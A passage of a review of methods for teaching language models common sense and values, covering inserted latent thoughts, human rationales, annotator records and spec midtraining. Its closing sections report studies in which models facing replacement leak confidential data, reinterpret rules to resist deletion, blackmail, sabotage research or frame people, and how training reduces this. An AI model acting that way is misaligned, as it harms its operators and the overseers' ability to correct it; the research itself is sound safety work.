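If a stronger model has to write every thought, the method can't do much for the strongest models. Ruan and colleagues therefore had TinyLlama take over the writing:

1. Train TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, so that it learns what a thought looks like.
2. Have it write four candidate thoughts for each passage in a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens.
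3. Give each candidate the weight w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
4. Train a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the passages with the chosen thoughts.
5. Use this new model to write better thoughts for the same collection, and repeat.

The numerator, p(Z) · p(X | Z), is higher for thoughts that are simple and make the passage easier to predict. The denominator corrects for some thoughts coming up more readily than others.

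For example, suppose the earlier text is "I left the car at the car wash and walked to work" and the passage is "At five I went back to collect it". The probabilities here are invented, and real sentences have much smaller ones.

| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays at the car wash until somebody fetches it. | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
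| The writer walks to work to save petrol. | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With only these two candidates, the procedure picks the useful thought 80% of the time (0.12 out of 0.15). The other 20% of the time, it would add the plausible but incorrect petrol thought to the training text, even though the writer walked because the car was being washed.

The weights measure how well a thought fits the text, and the procedure never checks whether the thought is true. The claim about the Coriolis effect could therefore get a high weight, because someone who believes it is quite likely to ask that reader's question.

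Scores on MATH rose over three rounds, and over four rounds when Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on similar problems before the test. The models also beat ones trained on the same number of tokens of plain text. Choosing among more candidates per passage helped, at least up to eight.

As a side effect, GSM8K scores without fine-tuning fell from round to round, although they stayed above those of the models trained on plain text. The later models were also worse at predicting general web text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematics weakened the models' grasp of ordinary language, which would be counterproductive if the aim were common sense. Running the same loop on general text might avoid the problem, but they leave that to future work.

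### Longer thoughts, and a stronger model to write them

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) simplified the method in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*. They left each document whole and added a long passage after it, in which another model imitates an expert thinking the document through. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of these extended documents, using Qwen3-8B to write the added passages. They trained a second model on 100 billion tokens of the plain documents, which included about three times as many documents.

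The thoughts raised the score on GSM8K from 19.2% to 50.1% and on MATH from 9.1% to 21.8%. Wang and colleagues ran no commonsense test. The closest tests they ran were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. BoolQ rose from 66.5% to 75.0% and MMLU from 26.2% to 46.7%. Some of the MMLU gain may come from learning to state an answer clearly, because the plain model did little better than random guessing among four options and the scoring counted any answer in an unreadable form as wrong.

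The instruction in this study is poorly suited to teaching common sense. It tells the model to focus on "complex and informative aspects" and to "Skip trivial details", but the facts that writers leave out are mostly trivial to an expert. The thoughts the model generated were longest for subjects such as mathematics and physics, so the method adds less to everyday text.

The results were mixed on simpler material, a news item about a rare pigeon rediscovered in Papua New Guinea. The 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the thoughts usefully explained that "critically endangered" means at high risk of extinction, but it also wrote that "pigeons are flightless too", which is false.

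*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) added thoughts to general and mathematical web text and used the result to midtrain Llama-3-8B. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, decided where a text needed a thought and wrote it. After 10.5 billion tokens, Llama-3-8B averaged 22.2% on four mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science, compared with 10.0% after the same number of tokens of plain text. After a further stage of training on mathematics problems, the averages were 34.8% and 16.5%.

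Next, Llama-3-8B reads the start of a passage, writes its own thought and continues the passage. The larger model compares the continuation with the real one, and training rewards the thoughts that led to a good match. Unlike copying, this favours thoughts that help the model work out what comes next. It raised the average before the mathematics stage to 33.5%, with fewer training tokens in total.

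Qwen3-8B was already strong at mathematics, and training on inserted thoughts lowered its GSM8K score from 90.7% to 63.9%, while plain text lowered it only to 82.2%. A short period of training with rewards brought the score back to 89.1%. A capable model can evidently lose a good deal of its skill by imitating someone else's explanations, which is a warning for the leading models of 2026, since they are far more capable than Qwen3-8B.

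### Thoughts in ordinary web text

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what teaching common sense would require, because it uses only general web text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of this text. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct insert up to 32 thoughts into each document, using nearly the same instruction as in the mathematics experiment. The thoughts averaged 424 tokens each, so a document of ordinary length grew into what they call a megadoc.

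They measured how well the model predicted unseen web text without thoughts in it, then estimated how much more real text an ordinary model would need to match it. They also averaged the scores on PIQA, the test of everyday tasks, and on two school science tests, SciQ and ARC Easy.

| Added to each document | Equivalent amount of real text | Average gain on three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32 separate paraphrases | 1.48 times | 5 points |
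| 32 paraphrases joined into one megadoc | 1.64 times | 6 points |
| 32 thoughts inserted into the document | 1.80 times | 9 points |

Thoughts did best, even though they were shorter than the paraphrases. But joining the paraphrases end to end, which adds no background, gave half of the improvement from 1.48 to 1.80. The gain on the three tests is promising, but Kim and colleagues don't report PIQA separately, so the gain could come mostly from science questions.

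### The only separate commonsense scores

Only one of these studies, by Tan and colleagues, reports separate results on commonsense tests, and those results come from a different experiment that added no background to the text. The researchers had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write 16 continuations of each passage. The larger model judged the continuations, and the smaller one was then trained to make the best more likely and the worst less likely. In one version the larger model judged overall quality, and in another it also judged factual accuracy. The table compares both versions with ordinary further training on the same collection of web text.

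| Test | Ordinary training | Judged for quality | Judged for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.7 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| PIQA | 74.2 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Social IQa | 42.2 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |

The scores rose by 0.9 to 4.6 points, a larger gain than web addresses gave in the commonsense average in the labelling experiments. But judging 16 continuations takes far more computing power than ordinary training, so the comparison isn't equal. The result shows that feedback from a stronger model can improve commonsense scores, but not that restoring unstated background can.

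### More tokens, a stronger teacher or restored context

All these gains might have little to do with what the writers left out. A model could improve because it trains on more text, or because the thoughts contain knowledge from a stronger model.

Extra tokens can't explain most of the results, because Ruan, Wang and Tan each compared runs with equal numbers of training tokens. Wang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 billion tokens of plain text before fine-tuning it. The model scored 59.8% on a set of MATH problems, the same as without this extra training, but 72.0% when the text included thoughts. These comparisons don't count the computing power used to write the thoughts.

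Training length matters more in the megadocs study. The best runs with megadocs took about five times as many training steps as the best runs with separate paraphrases, because the model could train longer before it began to overfit. When Kim and colleagues used the settings that suited the paraphrases, megadocs still helped, but their advantage stopped growing with the number of thoughts.

A stronger teacher is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. TinyLlama's loop is the best evidence that the teacher doesn't explain all of them. Each round started from the same base model and used the same passages, and GPT-4o-mini contributed nothing new after the start, so the improvement between rounds must have come from better thoughts. But the loop began with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, and therefore doesn't show that a model could learn to write useful ones without help.

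Two other findings support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Wang and colleagues got better results on six of eight tests when a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the thoughts than when one with 7 billion did. However, the smaller writer wasn't independent of larger models, because both writers had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that a larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more from the added text than the small one did. The benefit should have shrunk if it came only from the gap between teacher and student, although the larger student was still far weaker than its teacher.

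Even when a model improves without a teacher, the gain may come from restatement rather than restored context. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on its own paraphrases of a set of articles. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from repeating the originals. Paraphrasing evidently helps a model learn the content, and a latent thought often restates part of its passage.

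So the thoughts do more than lengthen training or pass on a teacher's knowledge. The evidence that they work by supplying unstated background is much weaker and rests mainly on the 13-point gain from pairing on GSM8K. For common sense, the most useful next experiment would apply the method to stories, diaries and advice columns, and ask for the facts the writer thought too obvious to mention.

### Raising a model instead of training it

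*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting the whole training corpus as the experience of a single reader. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, and they are concerned more with values than with common sense. Developers currently teach a model most of its skills first and its values afterwards, which Aydin and colleagues compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". People can often use a clever prompt to get around values added so late.

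They blame this partly on the corpus, which comes from countless authors, so a model learns to imitate any of them and has no settled character of its own. If every text reached the model through the same first-person perspective, they argue, its knowledge, skills and values would be harder to separate.

In the simplest version, *Moby Dick* would begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". More ambitious versions would turn facts into conversations. Instead of an encyclopedia entry on forestry, the model would read about a kind grandfather explaining how to manage a forest and why to look after it. The material would also progress from simple to difficult, just as a child learns to count before studying advanced mathematics.

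The simple version would probably do little for common sense, because it works like a label and supplies nothing that Melville left out. The conversations are more promising, because children ask about things adults don't bother to write down. A rewritten car-wash story might go like this: "I read about a man who left his car at the car wash and walked to work. I asked Grandpa how the car would get home. He said the man would have to go back for it, because a car stays where you leave it." The order could also help if, before reading about errands, the model learned that objects stay where people leave them.

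Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the values before training starts, and that nobody knows how to write values down precisely. They reply that stories can convey values without a formal list, as they do for children. They also acknowledge that companies may prefer a neutral model that they can adapt to many products, but they doubt that such a model is neutral, since it has already absorbed the values in its training text.

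Today's models would also have to do the rewriting, and Aydin and colleagues consider these models' values superficial. They argue that this needn't matter because nobody would be trying to trick the models during the rewriting. But models also make mistakes when nobody is tricking them, as they did when writing about the Coriolis effect and flightless pigeons. A child who hears such mistakes from a trusted grandfather has little reason to doubt them.

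An experiment by Tan and colleagues bears on the idea of teaching values from the start. They used one model to rewrite the unsafe passages in web text, then trained another from scratch on the result. The second model scored 96.7% on safety tests, compared with 85.2% for a model trained on the original text. They didn't use a first-person reader or put the material in order. They also didn't check whether the safer behaviour was harder to remove afterwards, which is the main advantage Aydin and colleagues expect.

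## Collecting people's explanations and recording who gave them

A model that writes out the background to a text has to guess what people took for granted, but researchers can also ask people directly. When people label a training example, for instance by choosing the right answer to a question, they can add a rationale explaining why the label is right. Developers can also record who the labelers were, what they saw and how they understood the task, because the right label may depend on all of these.

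### Three uses for one explanation

One CommonsenseQA question asks whether somebody getting ready for a long hike put the food in a recycling center, a house or a backpack. An ordinary training example contains only the question, the options and the right answer, "backpack". A person who explained this answer wrote "Backpacks are used on hikes", which is true but omits the most important reason, that the hiker has to bring the food along. People evidently leave out the obvious even when asked to explain.

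Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to use such a rationale. Let x be the question with its options, y the right answer and e the rationale. Each use gives training a different quantity to minimise:

- As extra input: −log p(y | x, e). The model reads the question together with "Backpacks are used on hikes" and learns to choose "backpack".
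- As required output: −log p(y, e | x). The model reads only the question and has to produce both the answer and the explanation.
- As a guide to which words matter: −log p(y | x) + λR. A person highlights words such as "hike" and "food". R measures how much the model relies on the other words, and λ sets how strongly training discourages this.

If explanations are given to the model as extra input, somebody has to supply one every time the model answers a question. Requiring the model to output the explanation itself avoids this problem, but Hase and Bansal found that none of the earlier studies they reviewed had made a model more accurate that way.

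### Explanations for CommonsenseQA

For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected the hiking explanation and thousands of others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw each question with its options and right answer, highlighted the words that justified the answer, and then wrote a short explanation. The web form rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or merely copied from the question or an option. The researchers later deleted formulaic ones, such as "[answer] is the only option that is obvious", and had workers replace them. The resulting dataset, CoS-E, contains one worker's explanation for each of 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions.

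Nobody supplies an explanation with a new question, so Rajani and colleagues trained a model to write its own, a method they named CAGE:

1. Fine-tune GPT, an early OpenAI model, to write the human explanation after reading the question, the options and the words "commonsense says". GPT doesn't see the right answer.
2. Have GPT write an explanation of up to 20 tokens for every question, including the test questions.
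3. Train BERT, a Google model, to choose an option after reading the question and GPT's explanation.

For the hiking question, GPT wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", which is arguably more helpful than the human version.

CAGE answered 64.7% of the test questions correctly, ten points more than the previous best model and about 31 points fewer than people. The previous best model was GPT without explanations, so the ten-point gain also includes the change from GPT to BERT. On the development questions, BERT scored 63.8% without explanations and 72.6% with CAGE, a gain of nearly nine points. When BERT trained on the human explanations but had none at test time, it scored 65.5%, a gain of 1.7 points that is more relevant to an assistant that has to answer unaided.

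CAGE's gain didn't carry over to other tests. On a newer version of CommonsenseQA with five options per question, CAGE scored 55.7%, one point below BERT alone, while training on human explanations and testing without them gave 58.2%. Rajani and colleagues also had GPT explain questions from two other tests, one about the next scene in a video and one about the ending of a story, and scores fell slightly on both. Some of GPT's explanations for the newer CommonsenseQA contained the right answer, but BERT still chose a different option.

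### What the workers wrote

The filters missed many poor explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) counts 529 copies of "rivers flow trough valleys" and 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant" among the explanations for the newer version. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) quotes the explanation "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", given for a question about what a cat can do instead of talking.

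Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted all 1,221 development explanations for the newer version by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave the answer away:

| | Gives the answer away | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds no background | 44.8% | 43.7% |

Only one explanation in 20 supplied knowledge from which a reader could work out the answer, as a rationale should. One example, for a question about a punctured basketball, is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it".

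Another group wrote a more careful set of explanations, ECQA, which covers why each option is right or wrong. In a sample of 120 questions, raters found useful background in 86% of ECQA's explanations and 30% of CoS-E's. But ECQA's explanations gave away the answer more often. People who saw the explanation and the options but not the question picked the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E.

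This leakage matters when comparing ways to use a rationale. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a small Google model, in three ways on each dataset and tested each version the same way it was trained. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Explanations | None | As required output | As extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (three options) | 69.5 | 64.6 | 87.8 |
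| ECQA (five options) | 57.2 | 51.3 | 98.9 |

T5 performed worse when it had to generate explanations. Including people's explanations in its input made it almost perfect on ECQA, but the people who wrote them knew the answers, so much of this gain probably came from explanations that revealed the answers.

Models trained with explanations also came to depend on them. Sun and colleagues' T5 scored 57.0% when trained and tested without explanations. After training with an ECQA explanation for every question, it scored 38.1% when tested without them. When only 5% of the training questions had explanations, it scored 54.1% on the same test. Models trained only on text with web addresses had a similar weakness, which a cooldown without addresses fixed.

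The clearest evidence that background knowledge helps comes from QuaRTz, a set of questions about how quantities relate, such as whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement that doesn't reveal the answer, here that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. T5 scored 70.9% without the statements and 81.5% when it had them in both training and testing. When it trained with the statements but had to answer without them, it scored 64.7%. T5 had learned to use the statements when they were provided, but apparently not to recall the knowledge in them.

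Sun and colleagues' headline result for CoS-E is weaker than it looks. They report a 47% improvement from adding explanations to 5% of the training questions, but this is a relative gain, from 40.7% to 59.9%, on the 59 questions whose explanation adds background without giving away the answer. The baseline model was also given explanations at test time without being trained to use them, which lowered its score on the full test from 57.0% to 46.1%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from reversing that drop. Even explanations that neither added background nor gave away the answer produced a gain of nearly nine points.

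### When a model can learn from explanations

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a much larger collection, suggests that quantity alone doesn't solve the problem. It added explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the first describes a baby playing with a guitar and the second is "A blonde baby", the right label is "neutral", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde".

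*NILE* (2020) describes how workers first highlighted the words that decided the label and then had to use those words in their explanation. *NILE* still discarded about 3% of the training examples because the explanation repeated one of the example's sentences in full.

According to Rajani and colleagues, Camburu and colleagues found that training a model to give a label and then explain it lowered accuracy by less than a point, and making it explain first lowered accuracy by about two points more. A model that saw only the human explanation, and neither sentence, chose the right label 96.8% of the time, so the explanations again revealed the label.

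Hase and Bansal avoided this leak by never showing a model the explanation for the example it is labeling. Their system gives the model the most relevant explanations from other training examples. They first tried it on an artificial task with sequences of 20 numbers. In one sequence, the opening number 962 stands for two pairs, (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the second number indicates that the first pair applies. The label is 1 because the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. An explanation lists the pairs that 962 stands for, so it also helps with every other sequence that starts with 962.

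With 5,000 training sequences, the model scored about 62% without explanations and over 98% with them. Using ten times as many sequences without explanations raised the score only to 87%, so a good explanation can help far more than extra examples.

The advantage disappeared on real data. With the full e-SNLI training set, retrieved explanations raised accuracy from 91.1% to 91.4%, which is within the margin of error. They also gave no significant gain on two datasets for identifying how people or things in a sentence are related, although doubling the training examples in one of them from 5,000 to 10,000 did give a significant gain.

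Hase and Bansal conclude that several conditions have to hold at once. The explanation must contain something the model can't easily infer, and it must be relevant to other examples. The model needs an easy way to find the explanation, like the number 962, and has to know how to interpret it. The search system and the model that uses its results must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

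Everyday explanations are often hard to reuse. "Not all babies are blonde" helps with few other sentence pairs. "The car has to be at the car wash" would help with a question about a dog groomer, but that question shares hardly any words with the one about the car wash, so a search system might never connect them. An explanation written as a general rule, such as "whatever you want cleaned has to be there", would be easier to reuse.

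### Model-written rationales and reasons for preferences

Sun and colleagues also compared human explanations with ones from T5, a model trained on the human ones. Raters found background knowledge in 63% of ECQA's human explanations and 42% of T5's. Using T5's explanations at test time lowered scores to about 45%, compared with 57% for a model that used none. T5 is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about explanations from 2026 models.

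Explanations from a stronger model don't guarantee a gain, though. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning Augmentation in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Nguyen, Luu and Dang (2026) had GPT-4o explain the sentiment in restaurant and laptop reviews, including reviews that only imply an opinion. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma-7B with and without these explanations as extra input.

| Test reviews | Without explanations | With GPT-4o's explanations |
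|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, all | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Restaurants, implied opinion | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Laptops, all | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| Laptops, implied opinion | 81.1 | 76.0 |

The only gain amounts to two reviews out of 1,120. The largest loss is about nine reviews out of 174, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o read too much into plain technical specifications. Another likely reason is that the fine-tuned model was relying on a less accurate model, since GPT-4o scored only 72.0% on the implied laptop opinions when it classified them itself. The experiment had no human explanations for comparison.

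Developers often train assistants on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and they can also collect the reason for each choice. Suppose the better answer to the car-wash question is "Drive, because the car has to be there", and the worse one is a long paragraph about the benefits of walking. The model can't learn from the choice alone whether the person wanted a shorter answer, disliked walking or noticed the missing car. A reason such as "the other answer leaves the car at home" would make this clear. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024), Just and colleagues had a model write such reasons for existing preference pairs, and report that training on them needed fewer pairs. The model's reasons may differ from those of the people who made the choices.

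Hase and Bansal used an artificial task to test whether an explanation that named only the two numbers determining the label could steer a model away from a misleading pattern. Accuracy stayed around 75%, about what a model would get by using both the relevant pair and the irrelevant one. Nothing indicated to the model that the two extra numbers were an instruction. Current assistants interpret a sentence like "the other answer leaves the car at home" far better, but developers would still need to check that training on it changes which feature the model relies on. The matched pairs with and without a hidden constraint would be a suitable test.

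### The same message in two conversations

An explanation covers why a label is right, but not the situation in which somebody gave the label. Suppose an annotator has to judge whether the writer of "Great, I'll walk then" is pleased. The message looks cheerful on its own, and it probably is if it answers "The café is just round the corner", but the writer is more likely to be annoyed if it answers "I've lost your car keys".

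Two annotators may give the same reply opposite labels because only one of them saw the earlier message. If the dataset keeps only the reply and the label, a model can't distinguish this disagreement from carelessness. Annotators may also understand the task differently. Someone who thinks the question is about polite wording could label the reply positive even after reading the earlier message.

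The car-wash question has the same ambiguity. Some people in Opper AI's survey chose to walk. That answer was sensible if they pictured the car already at the car wash and a mistake if they forgot about the car, but the survey records "walk" in either case. Asking people where they had imagined the car would separate the two.

VisualCOMET is a collection of 1.4 million statements about what people in pictures intend and what happens before and after. Annotators could watch short clips from before and after each picture, but *Super-Prompting* (Rezaei and Reformat, 2022) points out that the dataset doesn't include the clips. A model trained on it has to reproduce the annotators' conclusions without some of the evidence behind them.

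Rezaei and Reformat added automatic captions, guesses at facial expressions and related concept words, but didn't restore the clips. With these additions, GPT-2, a small model, needed only 35% to 40% of the annotated data to match its usual scores. Those scores measure how closely the model's wording resembles the human statements, so they are only a rough guide to whether it understood the scene.

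### Keeping a record of the annotator

*Situated Ground Truths* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2024) presents SituAnnotate, a format for recording where labels come from. It links each label to the annotator (a person, group or program), the time and place, the pay arrangement and the dataset. Records of people can include the country they grew up in and their political or religious affiliation, and records of groups can give averages to protect privacy. These details might matter because a label can reflect the labeller's culture more than the picture. In one of the paper's examples, an image dataset labels an indigenous person in traditional dress "half-naked".

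They tested whether the format could support 11 kinds of query, such as who gave a certain label and in which country. It supported all of them, but the test used a toy dataset about a single image, with programs as the annotators. They acknowledge that keeping such records takes extra time and money, and that no fixed format captures everything that shapes a person's judgment.

In *Stitching Gaps*, Martinez Pandiani, Lazzari and Presutti (2024) used the format in a training experiment. Their classifier assigned each of 14,795 cultural images one of seven abstract concepts, such as comfort, danger or freedom. Eight programs first labelled the images with features such as objects, colours and emotions, and SituAnnotate stored each label with its origin. Adding this information to an ordinary image model raised its score from 0.30 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

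This gain must have come mainly from the labels themselves. Each program had one situation record that applied to every image, and a record that never varies can't help a classifier tell one image from another. The researchers also didn't compare labels with and without their origins, so the gain provides almost no evidence about the value of recording the situation.

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the survey answers of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their ratings of replies from 21 language models. The participants held the conversations themselves, so the dataset includes what each person had asked and read before giving a rating. Kirk and colleagues used it to study how preferences differ between people. Testing whether such records improve prediction would require a separate training experiment.

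Fixed survey answers may also miss the part of a person's background that influenced a particular judgment. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators described the position they were judging from as they gave each label. Some wrote from their own experience ("as a non-binary person"), some referred to "women in my family", and others imagined themselves in somebody else's place. The same annotator might mention gender for one item and ethnicity for another.

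A survey that lists both facts for every label can't show which one mattered. For common sense, the equivalent would be a note such as "I don't own a car" or "I assumed the car was at home" beside the answer it explains. The second note would be more useful for training because it states the assumption the answer depends on, and a model can check that assumption against a new user's question without knowing anything about the annotator.

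## Explaining the reasons for the behaviour a model is trained on

A note such as "I assumed the car was at home" explains a single answer. Developers can also explain a whole pattern of behaviour by telling a model what they want it to do and why before they train it on examples.

Developers have reason to explain the behaviour they train a model on, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand questions about short trips to car washes and tyre shops, and the right answer is always "drive". The model might learn to base its answer on what the errand requires. It might equally learn to recommend driving for every short trip, or for every trip to a business that deals with cars. Each rule gives the right answer to all thousand questions, so the examples don't show which one the developer meant.

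Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two rules A and B and a set of examples D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is how much more plausible rule A is than rule B after the examples, and the last factor is how much more plausible it was before them. If both rules predict the examples equally well, the middle factor is 1 and the examples don't change this ratio, however many there are. The developer can then add examples on which the rules disagree, such as a trip to buy a gift card, or state rule A to make it more plausible beforehand.

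A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but the formula is a useful guide. It also shows that a few stray training examples can cancel an explanation. If the explanation makes A a thousand times more plausible than B, three examples that are each ten times more likely under B are enough to do this.

### Documents that explain the behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Developers usually teach such a document by fine-tuning on conversations that follow it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, added a stage before that:

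1. Write a spec that sets out the wanted behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Have a language model write a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec, such as memos, blog posts and case studies.
3. Train the model on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction, between pretraining and fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations that show the behaviour.

The first experiment used preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, which could come from a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or neither. Before fine-tuning, one Llama 3.1-8B model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper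 items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the same tendencies more weakly.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and that including both in the same training data wasn't enough. If this holds for everyday knowledge, placing a fact about car washes near a story about an errand may teach a model little unless the text presents the choice of how to travel as a consequence of that fact.

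The more serious test used two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. Each played a company's email agent that discovers it is about to be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no email or tools. The table shows how often the models did something harmful, averaged over four training runs.

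| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents, so part of the documents' advantage is efficiency.

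Li and colleagues then tested whether the reasons themselves mattered or only the extra detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more specific subrules to match the second's length. Both additions lowered the rate of harmful actions.

The reasons did better than the subrules at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify doing harm. For example, a model might argue that its deletion is irreversible, so a rule against irreversible actions requires it to resist. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted rules this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation helps in a way that more instructions don't, though it concerns how models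 misuse safety rules.

### What happened when others repeated it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that the documents could work in two ways. They might change what a model learns from the cheese conversations, as intended, or they might simply make it more pro-American by talking about American values at length. To separate the two, they calculated

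T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese),

where T is how strongly the model shows the wider value. The result is positive only if the documents have a larger effect when the cheese conversations follow.

Baines and colleagues tested six models with two sets of documents each. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model's results were +0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability. In three of the models, the pro-American documents worked better without the cheese conversations. The effect looks small and unreliable, but this isn't a refutation, because the researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and ran each version only once.

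The email-agent result held up much better. When they tested the released Qwen models, they measured harmful actions in 3% and 11% of cases, close to the published 5% and 7%. They also replaced some of the fine-tuning conversations with ones that violated the spec. Replacing 2% raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, still far below the 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Replacing 20% returned the rate to 67%, its level before any of this training.

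A larger experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to sea voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Fine-tuning used 8,192 assignments in which both approaches pick the same crew. The test used cases where they disagree. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters:

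| Documents describe | Follows the documents after ambiguous fine-tuning | Follows them when 2% of the examples say the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The middle column strongly supports the basic idea, since two models trained on identical examples did opposite things. The last column shows the weakness that Bayes' rule predicts, with only 164 examples outweighing 190 million tokens of documents. This may be rational, because the other 98% of the examples don't show what to do when fairness and profit conflict, and the model followed the only ones that did. But real training sets contain many stray examples, and a developer who relies on documents would have to find them.

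Baines and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning a model on some of the charter's clauses would make it follow the others. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of five clauses and left out two, which appeared only in the documents. The model followed those two 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that hadn't been trained on documents about the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

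Training on examples of some rules can even weaken a model's use of others. In another test, models read about a fictional version of the programming language Python and then practised four of its unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of four other rules fell from 75% before the practice to 50% after the longer version. Similarly, if a developer explains every kind of hidden constraint but then fine-tunes only on errands that need a car, the model might become less likely to consider closing times.

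The charter documents are a poor test of whether explaining the reasons for rules helps. They describe a clerk's aim as applying the charter exactly, and the instructions for generating them never call for an explanation of why each rule is fair. The Qwen results suggest that reasons would help, but nobody has tried adding them to the charter.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has used related methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in three staged situations that gave it the chance. The model took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

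They first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude on similar situations in which the assistant behaves well, but this helped surprisingly little. Next they kept the situations but generated new answers under hidden instructions to care about honesty, openness and human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers avoided the harmful option and discussed why it would be wrong. Finally they built a set in which the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, a user asks whether to loosen human control over a power grid's automatic defences, and Claude gives a considered answer.

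| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, behaviour with ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set worked as well as one 28 times its size, even though it was much less similar to the test. The model trained on it also scored best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in a broader assessment. This is consistent with the model having learned a principle.

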